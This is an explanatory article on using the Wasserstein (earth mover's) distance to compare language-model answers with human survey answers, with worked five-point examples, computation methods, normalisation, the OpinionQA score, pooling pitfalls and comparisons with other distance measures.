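# Wasserstein distance between model and human response distributions, and the human-human baseline

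## What is compared when model answers are set beside human answers

The Wasserstein distance between model and human response distributions measures how closely a large language model reproduces people's answers to the same questions. A response distribution is the share of answers at each point of the answer scale, for one question and one group of people or set of model runs. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Researchers use it to check simulated surveys, in which a model answers in place of human respondents. Response distributions also differ between groups of people, so some researchers compare the model's distance with the human-human baseline, which is the distance between two sets of human answers.

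Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, imagines a Californian voter who wants to know how a ballot measure will fare without waiting for a poll. A simulated survey, if it works, could tell them quickly and cheaply, but it would have to estimate the share of voters who choose each answer. Jo also reproduces a question from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults about what priority the federal government should give to more spending on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done. A model that always replied "a top priority" would match the most common human answer but fail to represent the nearly half of respondents who answered differently.

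### The terms, on one five-point question

Suppose a survey asks people how much they agree with a statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The shares giving each answer below are invented.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Share at or below this answer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The top row of shares is the response distribution. The row below it is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the share of answers at or below each point on the scale. Here, 60% of people answered 3 or lower.

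The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF. It takes a share u and returns the lowest answer at which the CDF reaches u. "Lowest" is needed because many respondents tie when there are only five possible answers. For example, a hundred respondents might line up from lowest answer to highest, with ten 1s, twenty 2s, thirty 3s, twenty-five 4s and fifteen 5s. The 25th person in line answered 2, the 50th answered 3 (the median), and the 75th answered 4.

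The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the answers, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, here 4 − 2 = 2. On a short scale, it changes in jumps. If six of the people who answered 2 had answered 3 instead, the 25th person's answer would become 3 and the IQR would drop from 2 to 1.

The tails are the answers outside that middle half. The lowest quarter of this line contains all ten 1s and fifteen of the 2s, and the highest quarter contains ten of the 4s and all fifteen 5s. Some authors define the tails more narrowly, as the most extreme tenth or twentieth.

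### Why the average is not enough

The average answer in the table is 3.15. A model that answered 3 in 85% of runs and 4 in the other 15% would have the same average, but its IQR would be zero, and its answers would include no disagreement or strong agreement with the statement.

A model can nearly match the average human answer while giving much less varied answers. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 imitate each of the 2,012 Singaporeans who took part in the World Values Survey, 30 times each. One question asked whether euthanasia is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). When the model answered the whole questionnaire in a single call, its average was 4.10, close to the human average of 4.06. But the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, was 3.17 for the people and only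 1.05 for the model. Singaporeans disagree sharply about euthanasia, while the simulated answers mostly cluster near the average. Over all 27 questions, the model reproduced only about 23% of the human standard deviation.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a predictor can match the average human answer without matching the distribution of answers. In its human data, 52 Korean consumers said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under each of 12 promotions. One artificial predictor gives the human average for each promotion as everyone's answer. Its error in the mean is therefore zero, but its Wasserstein distance from the human answers is 2.665 packs. A cruder predictor ignores the promotion and returns the human answers from all 12 pooled together. It gets the averages slightly wrong, but its distance is 0.641 packs.

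Correlations do not reveal the problem either. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of 37 models as survey respondents, found that the models gave answers closer to the centre of the scale where people firmly agreed or disagreed. Shifting every answer toward the centre in this way leaves their order unchanged, and correlations mostly measure order.

### Four ways to get a distribution from a model

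A survey's response distribution is the share of people who gave each answer. For a single model, the researcher has to choose how to obtain these shares, and every option depends on how the model generates text. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. A setting called temperature reshapes that distribution. As a footnote in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, values below one favour the most likely tokens, values above one spread the probability out, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.

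Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting the answers. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, did this 500 times for each of 144 moral scenarios. The answers vary only because tokens are drawn at random. Their spread measures how evenly the model's probability is divided between answers to one prompt, which need not resemble how people divide. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, had 25 to 30 people rate, from 0 to 100, how likely one everyday event was to follow from another, such as bad traffic after a highway accident. They also ran eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, 30 times on each of the same 210 items. The models' answers almost never varied as much as the people's.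 Raising the temperature did not solve this, because the output often degenerated into random tokens before it varied as much as human answers.

Persona prompting adds a description of a respondent to each model call. The resulting answers form a simulated sample, which many authors call a "silicon sample", meant to stand in for a sample of people. Lam and colleagues described each Singaporean by 14 attributes, including age, religion, job and ethnicity, and told the model that a survey researcher was visiting. Answers in such a sample vary because the descriptions differ and because the model's output is random between runs of the same description. The variation between runs can be very small. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran 100 pairings of a persona with a question 50 times each on GPT-4o, now an old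 model, and 57% of the pairings produced the same answer every time.

How much the answers in a simulated sample vary depends heavily on what the researcher writes into the descriptions of respondents. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measures this variation with entropy, which on a five-point question runs from 0 bits when every answer is identical to 2.32 when all five are equally common. Real respondents averaged 2.20. The models scored 1.24 with no described respondent and 2.01 when data from one other questionnaire was added. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, found that the analytic decisions behind a simulated sample can also change the resulting estimates dramatically.

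Researchers can use token probabilities instead of sampling answers. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probability the model gives to each option's letter as the next token, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. If the model answers immediately with a single token, the result is the distribution that repeated sampling at temperature one would approach as the number of samples grows, and its spread means the same thing. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) treated this as the standard method at the time, but noted that the probability tends to concentrate on a few options.

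Reading a model's response distribution from its first-token probabilities works less well with newer models. In instruction-tuned models, these probabilities often do not match the answer the model then writes, a finding that *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites from earlier work. In reasoning models, the answer also depends on the steps written before it, so a probability read before those steps is the wrong one. Many providers also no longer show token probabilities. Microsoft's documentation, which *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes, lists temperature and token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. Claude Opus 5 also rejects temperature settings, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), so anyone sampling it repeatedly has to use whatever randomness the provider has chosen.

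Finally, the researcher can ask the model what percentage of American adults would pick each option. One call returns a whole distribution. Its spread estimates how much people disagree. It doesn't measure how much the model's own answers would vary, and the two can differ widely. When Jang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it output A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. The numbers were in the prompt, so this is evidence about sampling and not about knowledge of people. Dillion and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model states only the average and standard deviation it expects from people, and the researcher uses them to build a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.

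A published distance therefore depends on both the model and how it was questioned, so two papers can correctly report different distances for the same model and survey.

### Runs are not respondents

Variation across 500 runs of a model corresponds at best to the variation in one person's answers, not to the differences among 500 respondents. Survey theory treats a single person's answer as partly random because different considerations come to mind on different days. Answers from a population also vary because people differ from one another, and those differences persist when the survey is repeated.

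Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of the human variation that persona descriptions leave unexplained is supplied by repeated runs of a model. They built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, with 31 attributes each, and expressed their results as fractions of the variance of the human answers. The attributes accounted for 0.192 of that variance, leaving 0.808 unexplained. They then put 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variance between runs of the same persona averaged 0.098, about 12% of the unexplained human variance. Some of that unexplained variance must come from wavering and careless answering rather than lasting differences between people, so the comparison slightly understates the model's share. But even if half of it were noise, the runs would supply only about a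 quarter of the rest.

Further runs would not help. They pin down the model's own distribution more precisely and add no new people to it.

A wide distribution is not necessarily realistic, either. On a question about teaching children obedience, GPT-5-mini's answers had 1.467 times the human variance, and only 0.186 of that came from differences between runs. The rest came from differences between personas, which the model exaggerated by giving the descriptions far more influence on the answers than they have among the people described.

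### Two senses of "alignment"

Papers in this field often call a close match "distributional alignment". Meister and colleagues use the term for how well a model's distribution of answers matches that of a particular group of people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call the goal "distributional pluralism" and insist that any claim to have met it must name the population, whose true distribution is known only as an estimate from a survey. They show why the population matters with a made-up example in which 80% of one half of a population prefers option A, and 20% of the other half does. A model that swaps the two halves still matches the overall 50-50 split exactly, even though it is badly wrong about each half.

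Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" usually means that a system's goals, values and behaviour are the ones its makers or operators intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this as a common definition, but notes that the definitions in use are not all compatible and that, in practice, much safety research works with "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

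A model's answers can differ from a population's without the model behaving badly. The World Values Survey also asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The Singaporeans' average was 1.30 on the ten-point scale, so a few of them did not answer "never". In the study by Lam and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered "never" every time. The Wasserstein distance rightly counts this as an error in simulating Singaporeans, but hardly anyone would call it a failure of the model's values. Conversely, a model could reproduce public opinion exactly and still ignore its operator's instructions.

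### How far apart are two groups of people?

If a model's Wasserstein distance from the human answers on the five-point question is 0.1, its answers would have to move a tenth of a step on average to match them. Interpreting this distance requires knowing how far apart two groups of people would be on the same question. If two groups typically differ by 0.1, the model is as close to the human answers as a second group of people would be, but if they typically differ by 0.02, it is five times as far away.

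Two groups of people can differ more than one might expect. Dillion and colleagues split their human ratings of the moral scenarios in two 1,000 times and compared the average ratings from the two halves. The averages differed by a mean of 0.23 points on a scale from −4 to +4, and the difference was statistically significant in every split. A significant difference between a model's averages and human averages is therefore not enough to distinguish the model from another group of people. To compare whole distributions rather than averages, Kamath and colleagues had a new group of people rate 30 of their 210 items and used the distance between the two human groups as the standard for the models.

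## How the Wasserstein distance is computed

Researchers calculate the distance between a model and a group of people the same way they calculate the distance between two groups of people. The table below compares the people's answers to the five-point question with those of Model A, an invented model that usually answers 3 and never answers 1 or 5.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
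| Share of people | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Share of Model A's answers | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

### The cheapest plan

Let h(i) be the share of people who gave answer i, and m(j) the share of Model A's answers at j. A plan for turning the human distribution into the model's is a table of numbers π(i, j), each giving the share of all answers that moves from i to j. Where i and j are equal, the answers stay put. The ground distance d(i, j) is the distance between two possible answers, which on this scale is the number of steps between them, |i − j|. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

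W1(h, m) = min over π of Σ π(i, j) × d(i, j)

The sum Σ runs over every pair of answers i and j, and "min over π" means the lowest total of any permitted plan. In a permitted plan, no entry is negative, the shares that start at i add up to h(i), and the shares that end at j add up to m(j). Peyré and Cuturi (2018) illustrate the definition in *Computational Optimal Transport* with an operator who must ship raw material from warehouses to factories. Each warehouse's stock and each factory's demand are fixed, each route has a price per unit, and the operator wants the lowest total bill.

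An inefficient plan for the example would send 10% of the people at every answer to 2, 60% to 3 and 30% to 4. This produces Model A's distribution, but it moves answers by 1.05 steps on average. A better plan uses only single steps. It moves all the 1s to 2, all the 2s to 3, 10 of the 25 percentage points at 4 down to 3, and all the 5s to 4. The average move is then 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55 steps. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) notes that any permitted plan gives an upper bound on the distance, so W1 is at most 0.55 here.

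W1 is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For comparisons with a human baseline, this means that if two groups of people are 0.10 apart and Model A is 0.55 from one of them, it must be between 0.45 and 0.65 from the other.

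The 1 in W1 is the exponent p in the more general distance Wp, which raises each ground distance to the power p before averaging and then takes the p-th root. A larger p gives long moves more weight. For Model A, W2 is the square root of 0.55, or about 0.74. W2 values from one paper therefore can't be compared with W1 values from another.

The transport problem dates from 1781, when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a pit of the same volume but a different shape with the least work. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich reformulated it so that material from one place could go to several destinations, as the 4s do in the plan above. His work on the problem helped lead him to linear programming (optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints), for which he shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics. George Dantzig solved the transport problem numerically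 in 1949. Statisticians also call the measure Mallows' distance, after Colin Mallows. The name "Wasserstein" spread after Roland Dobrushin cited an earlier work by Wasserstein in 1970. In 2000 Yossi Rubner, Carlo Tomasi and Leonidas Guibas used the measure, under the name earth mover's distance, to retrieve similar images from a collection.

### The area between two CDFs

Computing the distance on an ordered scale doesn't require searching through plans. Among people, 30% of answers are 2 or lower, compared with only 10% for Model A, so any plan must move at least 20% of the answers across the boundary between 2 and 3. At every boundary, the minimum share of answers that must cross is the gap between the two CDFs at that point.

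| Fence between | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at or below | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Model A at or below | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

An answer that moves from i to j crosses |i − j| boundaries between adjacent scale points, so the average distance answers move under a plan equals the sum of the shares that cross each boundary. The share crossing a boundary must be at least the gap between the two cumulative distributions there. The four gaps add up to 0.55, so no plan can have a smaller average distance. The single-step plan's average is exactly 0.55, so W1 is 0.55 scale points.

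For a question with N equally spaced options, the formula is

W1 = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(N − 1) − G(N − 1)|

where F is the human CDF and G the model's. The last option drops out because both CDFs equal 1 there. If the options are not equally spaced, each gap has to be multiplied by the width of the step it belongs to. On a continuous scale the sum becomes an integral, and W1 is the area between the two CDF curves.

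Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, apply the formula to a World Values Survey question on how important God is in the respondent's life, rated from 1 to 10. They asked the Polish model Bielik-11B to answer 100 times as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. It answered 5 about 90% of the time. Survey respondents in that group gave answers across the whole scale, and 37% chose 10. The nine CDF gaps add up to about 3.3, so the model's answers would have to move by about a third of the scale on average to match the respondents' answers.

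### The gap between quantiles

The same area can also be cut into horizontal strips. Each strip is then a share of the respondents, and its length is the gap between the two quantile functions at that share:

W1 = the integral from u = 0 to u = 1 of |Q(u) − R(u)| du

Here Q is the human quantile function and R is the model's. In the example, this means lining up 100 of Model A's answers from lowest to highest beside the previous section's line of 100 people, and comparing the two answers at each place.

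| Places in line | 1–10 | 11–30 | 31–60 | 61–70 | 71–85 | 86–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model A's answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Fifty-five of the hundred places have a gap of one step, so the average gap is 0.55 again. This form also lets a researcher add up the distance for one part of the line at a time.

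The two formulas always agree because pairing human and model answers by rank never moves probability in both directions across the same boundary between adjacent answers. Let F denote the human CDF and G the model CDF. At the boundary just above answer k, the pair at share u crosses upward, from a human answer at or below k to a model answer above it, only when G(k) < u ≤ F(k). It crosses downward only when F(k) < u ≤ G(k). At most one of these ranges can exist at a given boundary, and its length is the CDF gap there. Pairing by rank therefore moves the least possible probability across every boundary at once.

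For two samples of equal size, the distance can be computed directly from the data by sorting both lists, pairing lowest with lowest and so on up to the highest, and averaging the absolute differences. Jang, Won and colleagues (2025) use this form in *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, where the sorted values are the times at which nerve cells fire.

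In *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, Nguyen (2025) uses swaps to prove that pairing responses in sorted order minimizes the total distance between them. Suppose two people answered 2 and 4, and two model runs answered 3 and 5. Pairing 2 with 5 and 4 with 3 crosses the pairs and gives a total distance of 3 + 1 = 4. Swapping partners pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, which reduces the total to 2. Any pairing that is out of order contains two crossed pairs, and uncrossing them never increases the total distance. Repeated swaps eventually produce the sorted pairing, so no other pairing has a smaller total distance.

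Nguyen states the result for costs that grow faster and faster with distance, such as the squared difference, where every uncrossing strictly lowers the cost. With the absolute difference that W1 uses, some uncrossings leave the cost unchanged. For example, if the people answered 1 and 2 and the runs answered 3 and 4, both pairings have a total cost of 4. The Wasserstein distance still has a single value, but several plans achieve it.

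The pairs also do not show which respondents the model got wrong. Each simulated answer belongs to a particular described person, but sorting discards that link. A model that swaps the opinions of two halves of a population, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example, can therefore still have a distance of zero.

### Unequal samples and survey weights

The CDF formula works unchanged when the two samples differ in size, for example with 2,000 survey respondents and 100 model runs, because it uses shares rather than counts. The sorting method has to be modified because the two sorted lists have different lengths.

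The simplest case with unequal sample sizes is when the larger size is an exact multiple of the smaller. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) notes that sorting still works in this case. For example, the simulation by Lam and colleagues has 30 simulated answers for every human one. To compute W1, one sorts both lists and compares the lowest human answer with each of the lowest 30 simulated answers, the next human answer with the next 30, and so on.

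When the two groups differ in size, each answer occupies a block of the line as wide as its weight, and the distance is calculated from the overlaps between the two groups' blocks. If two people answered 2 and 4 and three runs answered 3, 3 and 4, each person's answer fills half of the line and each run's answer fills a third.

| Part of the line | 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
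| Person's answer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Run's answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Width × gap | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The distance is 2/3 of a step. The second run's weight is split between the two people, which Kantorovich's version of the problem allows. Nguyen describes the general procedure, called the north-west corner rule. It starts with the lowest answer in each sorted list and matches as much weight as both answers have left. When an answer has no weight left, the procedure moves to the next one in that list and repeats the matching. Lists of n and m answers need at most n + m − 1 matches.

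Survey weights enter the calculation in the same way. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups so that the weighted sample resembles the population. Suppose the ten people who answered 1 belong to a group with half as many respondents as it should have, so each of them gets double weight. The human shares become 20/110, 20/110, 30/110, 25/110 and 15/110, which raises Model A's distance from 0.55 to 0.65.

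Researchers differ in whether they weight the human survey responses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the weights that the Pew Research Center supplies with its polls. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) borrows that paper's measure but defines the human shares by simply counting the people in each country who chose each option. A difference between two published distances can therefore reflect the weighting as well as the models.

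### Never below the gap in means

Model A's average answer is 3.20 and the people's is 3.15. This difference of 0.05 is much smaller than the Wasserstein distance of 0.55.

The plan with the least total movement shifts 30% of the answers up one step and 25% down one step. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of these movements, 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The means differ by only 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 because the upward and downward movements partly cancel.

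W1 is never smaller than the gap in means. Panaretos and Zemel define W1 as the smallest possible average of |X − Y|, where X is an answer from one distribution and Y is its partner from the other. The gap in means is the absolute value of the average of X − Y. The average of |X − Y| is at least as large because positive and negative differences can't cancel once their absolute values are taken. This holds for every pairing, including the one that gives the smallest average.

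W1 equals the difference between the two averages when all the movement is in one direction, so in that case it adds nothing to a comparison of averages. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, by Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), includes a test in which 50 people and nine models had to recall increasingly long strings of digits. The people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled strings of up to 20 without error. If each model's score is 20 and no person scored higher, all the movement is upward and the distance is 20 − 6.88 = 13.12 digits.

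The previous section described a model that answers 3 in 85% of runs and 4 in the rest. Its average answer is exactly the same as the people's, but its CDF gaps of 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15 add up to a distance of 0.80, which is worse than Model A's.

### Normalisation and the OpinionQA score

A distance of 0.55 is a larger difference on a five-point scale than on a ten-point one. To compare questions with different scales, researchers divide W1 by the width of the scale, which is the distance between two distributions when one has every answer at the bottom and the other has every answer at the top. This is the largest distance possible. A five-point scale is four steps wide, so Model A's normalised distance is 0.55/4 = 0.1375. On a ten-point scale, which is nine steps wide, it would be 0.55/9 = 0.061.

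Santurkar and colleagues turned this into a score for OpinionQA, their dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. For each question they subtract the normalised distance from one, then average over the set of questions:

alignment score = average over questions of [1 − W1/(N − 1)]

N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the width of the scale. A score of 1 means the two distributions match on every question. Model A would score 0.8625 on its one question.

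To compute the score, they first placed the options on a line. They numbered ordered options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compared refusals separately because refusals have no place in the order. When the last option was a hedge such as "about the same", they put it at the mean of the others. For example, if the options are "better", "worse" and "about the same", the first two are at 1 and 2 and the hedge is at 1.5. The line then has a width of 1, although N − 1 is 2. Anyone recomputing the score for such questions should divide by the actual width, because dividing by N − 1 would halve the distance.

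Liu and colleagues asked each model to state the percentage of people who would choose each option on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, then applied the score to the results. GPT-5, released in 2025, had the highest average score across all countries, at 0.8621. This is an average normalised distance of 0.138, almost the same as Model A's. On a five-point question, that distance is equivalent to moving answers by about 0.55 steps on average.

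Scores close to 1 make large relative differences in distance look small. In the same study, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.8972 for the United States and 0.7855 for Egypt. These scores correspond to normalised distances of 0.103 and 0.215, so the model's answers were about twice as far from the Egyptians' as from the Americans'.

Low scores are also often impossible. In the running example, the worst possible model answers 1 every time, which gives a distance of 2.15 steps and a score of 0.46. A model that always answers 3 scores 0.76. One that picks among the five options at random has a distance of only 0.25 and scores 0.94, well above Model A, because these people's answers are spread quite evenly. A score of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a model captures anything about the respondents, unless one also knows what a crude guess would have scored on the same questions.

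Other papers use the same construction under different names. Czolgowski and Iyasele report the normalised distance itself, so lower values are better. Wang and colleagues divide scores by the range of each memory task and call one minus the distance "humanlikeness", so higher values are better.

### Pooling answers hides mismatches

The OpinionQA score is calculated by finding a distance for each question and then averaging. Pooling the answers to all questions into one distribution and computing a single distance can give a very different result. Suppose there are two five-point questions, and everyone answers either 2 or 4.

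| | People: 2 | People: 4 | Model: 2 | Model: 4 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Question 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Both pooled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model gets the majority answer wrong on both questions. On each, 60% of the answers would have to move two steps, so the distance is 1.2 and the score is 0.70. When the two questions are pooled, these errors cancel and the model and human distributions appear to match perfectly.

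Pooling answers across questions can lower the distance but cannot raise it above the average of the separate distances. Combining the optimal plans for the separate questions gives a valid plan for the pooled answers, and the average movement under that plan equals the average of the separate distances. Pooling also allows other plans, such as using a surplus of 4s on one question to fill a shortage on another, and these can lower the distance.

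The cruder of Moon and colleagues' two instant-noodle predictors, for example, ignores the promotion. Its distance from the human answers is 0.641 packs when the answers are compared promotion by promotion. Pooling both its predictions and the human answers over the promotions would make the distance zero by construction.

Pooling groups of people hides errors in the same way. Czolgowski and Iyasele avoided this by computing a separate distance for each of 63 combinations of country, sex, age group and education. This made some groups small, and they accepted groups with as few as ten respondents, whose response distributions are very uncertain.

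### Several dimensions

Even a separate distance for each question does not show whether the model combines answers as people do. Suppose half of a group answers 1 to both of two questions and the other half answers 5 to both, while a model answers 1 and then 5 in half of its runs and 5 and then 1 in the rest. The distance is zero on each question, because the group's answers and the model's are both half 1s and half 5s, even though no one in the group gave either of the model's combinations.

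To detect this, a researcher can treat each pair of answers as a point in a plane and move points instead of single answers. The general definition still applies, but the researcher now has to choose the ground distance. The distance from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is 2 if we add up the steps on each question, and 1.41 if we measure along a straight line. The choice makes no difference for the model above, because each of its points is a distance of 4 from the nearest human point either way, so W1 is 4.

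Answers without an order, such as the names of political parties, also require a choice of distances. One could set the distance between any two different options to 1. The Wasserstein distance is then the share of answers that must change, which would be 0.35 for Model A.

The shortcuts for a single scale do not work for two questions together, because points in a plane have no single order in which to sort them. The researcher has to find the optimal plan by linear programming. With two five-point questions, each distribution covers 25 possible pairs of answers. The plan has 625 unknown entries and must satisfy 50 equations for its row and column totals, one of which follows from the others.

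According to Nguyen, standard methods take time proportional to n³ log n, where n is the number of distinct points, compared with n log n for sorting on a single scale. For a thousand points, the standard methods take about a million times as long, ignoring constants. Approximate methods such as the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a term that favours spread-out plans, reduce the time to roughly n² for a given precision.

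Another way around the problem is the sliced Wasserstein distance, the subject of Nguyen's book. It projects all the points onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance there by sorting, and averages the result over lines in many directions. In the example with two questions, the distance is zero along either axis and 2.83 along the diagonals, and the average over all directions is about 1.49. The sliced distance therefore detects the mismatch, but it is on a different scale from the full distance of 4, so the two are not directly comparable.

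## When this distance suits the answers, and when another measure does

The Wasserstein distance uses the positions of the answers on the scale. Some other measures use only their order, and some use neither. The choice of measure can determine which of two models looks closer to people. We can see this by adding a second invented model, Model B, to the five-point question.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
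|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Share of Model A's answers | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Share of Model B's answers | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The CDF gaps between the people and Model B are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.55. Model A's distance is also 0.55, so the two models are equally close to the people by W1, although Model A's answers cluster near the middle and Model B's are shifted upwards.

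### Five other measures

In the formulas below, h(i) and m(i) are again the human and model shares at answer i, and F and G are the two CDFs.

Total variation (TV) is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match:

TV = ½ × Σ |h(i) − m(i)|

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more common each answer is among people than in the model, and averages it over the people's answers:

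KL(h, m) = Σ h(i) × log2[h(i) / m(i)]

Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance compares each distribution with a, the average of the two, and takes the square root of the mean KL divergence:

JS = √[½ KL(h, a) + ½ KL(m, a)]

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the CDFs:

KS = max over k of |F(k) − G(k)|

The energy distance squares the CDF gaps before adding them, so large gaps count for more:

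E = 2 × Σ [F(k) − G(k)]²

The Cramér distance is the same sum without the factor of 2. Some authors take the square root of either one.

| Distance from the people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence (bits) | infinite | 0.16 |
| JS distance | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| KS statistic | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Energy distance | 0.165 | 0.175 |

TV, KL and JS compare the shares one answer at a time, so reordering the five answers would not change them. Model B is closer to the people on all three. W1, KS and the energy distance compare CDFs, which depend on the order, and on these measures the two models are about equally far from the people.

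### How many answers are misplaced, and how far

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two different answers are treated as 1 unit apart. Total variation therefore ignores how far apart different answers are.

This explains the disagreement over Models A and B. Model B misplaces fewer answers, but its errors are larger on average. There is always a plan that minimizes the total distance moved and leaves in place the answers that the two distributions share. For Model A, this plan moves 35% of the answers by an average of 1.57 steps. For Model B, it moves 20% by an average of 2.75 steps. Multiplying the share moved by the average distance gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.55 for both models.

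KL divergence is infinite for Model A because a quarter of the people answered 1 or 5 and the model never does. Even one such person would have made it infinite. A zero can also occur by chance, since a model that gives some answer 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never giving it in 100 runs. Researchers sometimes replace zeros with a small constant, but then the constant largely determines the result. Model A's divergence is about 1.6 bits if each zero is replaced with 0.001, and about 4.1 bits if it is replaced with 0.000001.

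KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. From Model A to the people, it is finite, at 0.58 bits, because people gave every answer that the model gives. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, warn that reversing the order could change a study's conclusion about whether a model represents people. JS distance avoids both problems because it is the same in both directions and cannot exceed 1 when the logarithms are in base 2.

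The KS statistic uses only the largest gap at any boundary. That gap is 0.20 for both models, at the boundary between 2 and 3 for Model A and between 3 and 4 for Model B. Either model could get worse at its other boundaries without changing the statistic, as long as no gap there exceeded 0.20.

### Are the steps equal?

W1 is easiest to defend when the answers are quantities, such as packs of noodles bought, digits recalled or minutes spent. The distance is then in the same units as the answers. If a person buys two packs of noodles and the model predicts four, the error is two packs.

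The answers to agree-disagree questions (Likert items) have an order but no natural unit. Numbering them from 1 to 5 assumes that moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large a change as moving from "neutral" to "agree". Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) note in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that the numbers attached to OpinionQA's options do not establish that the steps are equal. Equal spacing is more plausible for ratings from 1 to 10 with words only at the ends, because respondents see evenly spaced numbers, but it is still an assumption.

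Multiplying each CDF gap by the width of its step shows how much the spacing between answers matters. In the table below, either the two outer steps or the two inner steps are twice as wide as the others. The last two columns give the distance divided by the total width of the scale.

| Step widths | W1, Model A | W1, Model B | Normalised, A | Normalised, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
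| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.142 | 0.150 |

The tie between the models depends on treating the answer options as equally spaced. Model B is closer to the human responses if the steps between mild and strong opinions are larger than the steps on either side of neutral, and Model A is closer if they are smaller. The differences are small, so a researcher should give little weight to a similarly small gap between two real models on a Likert item.

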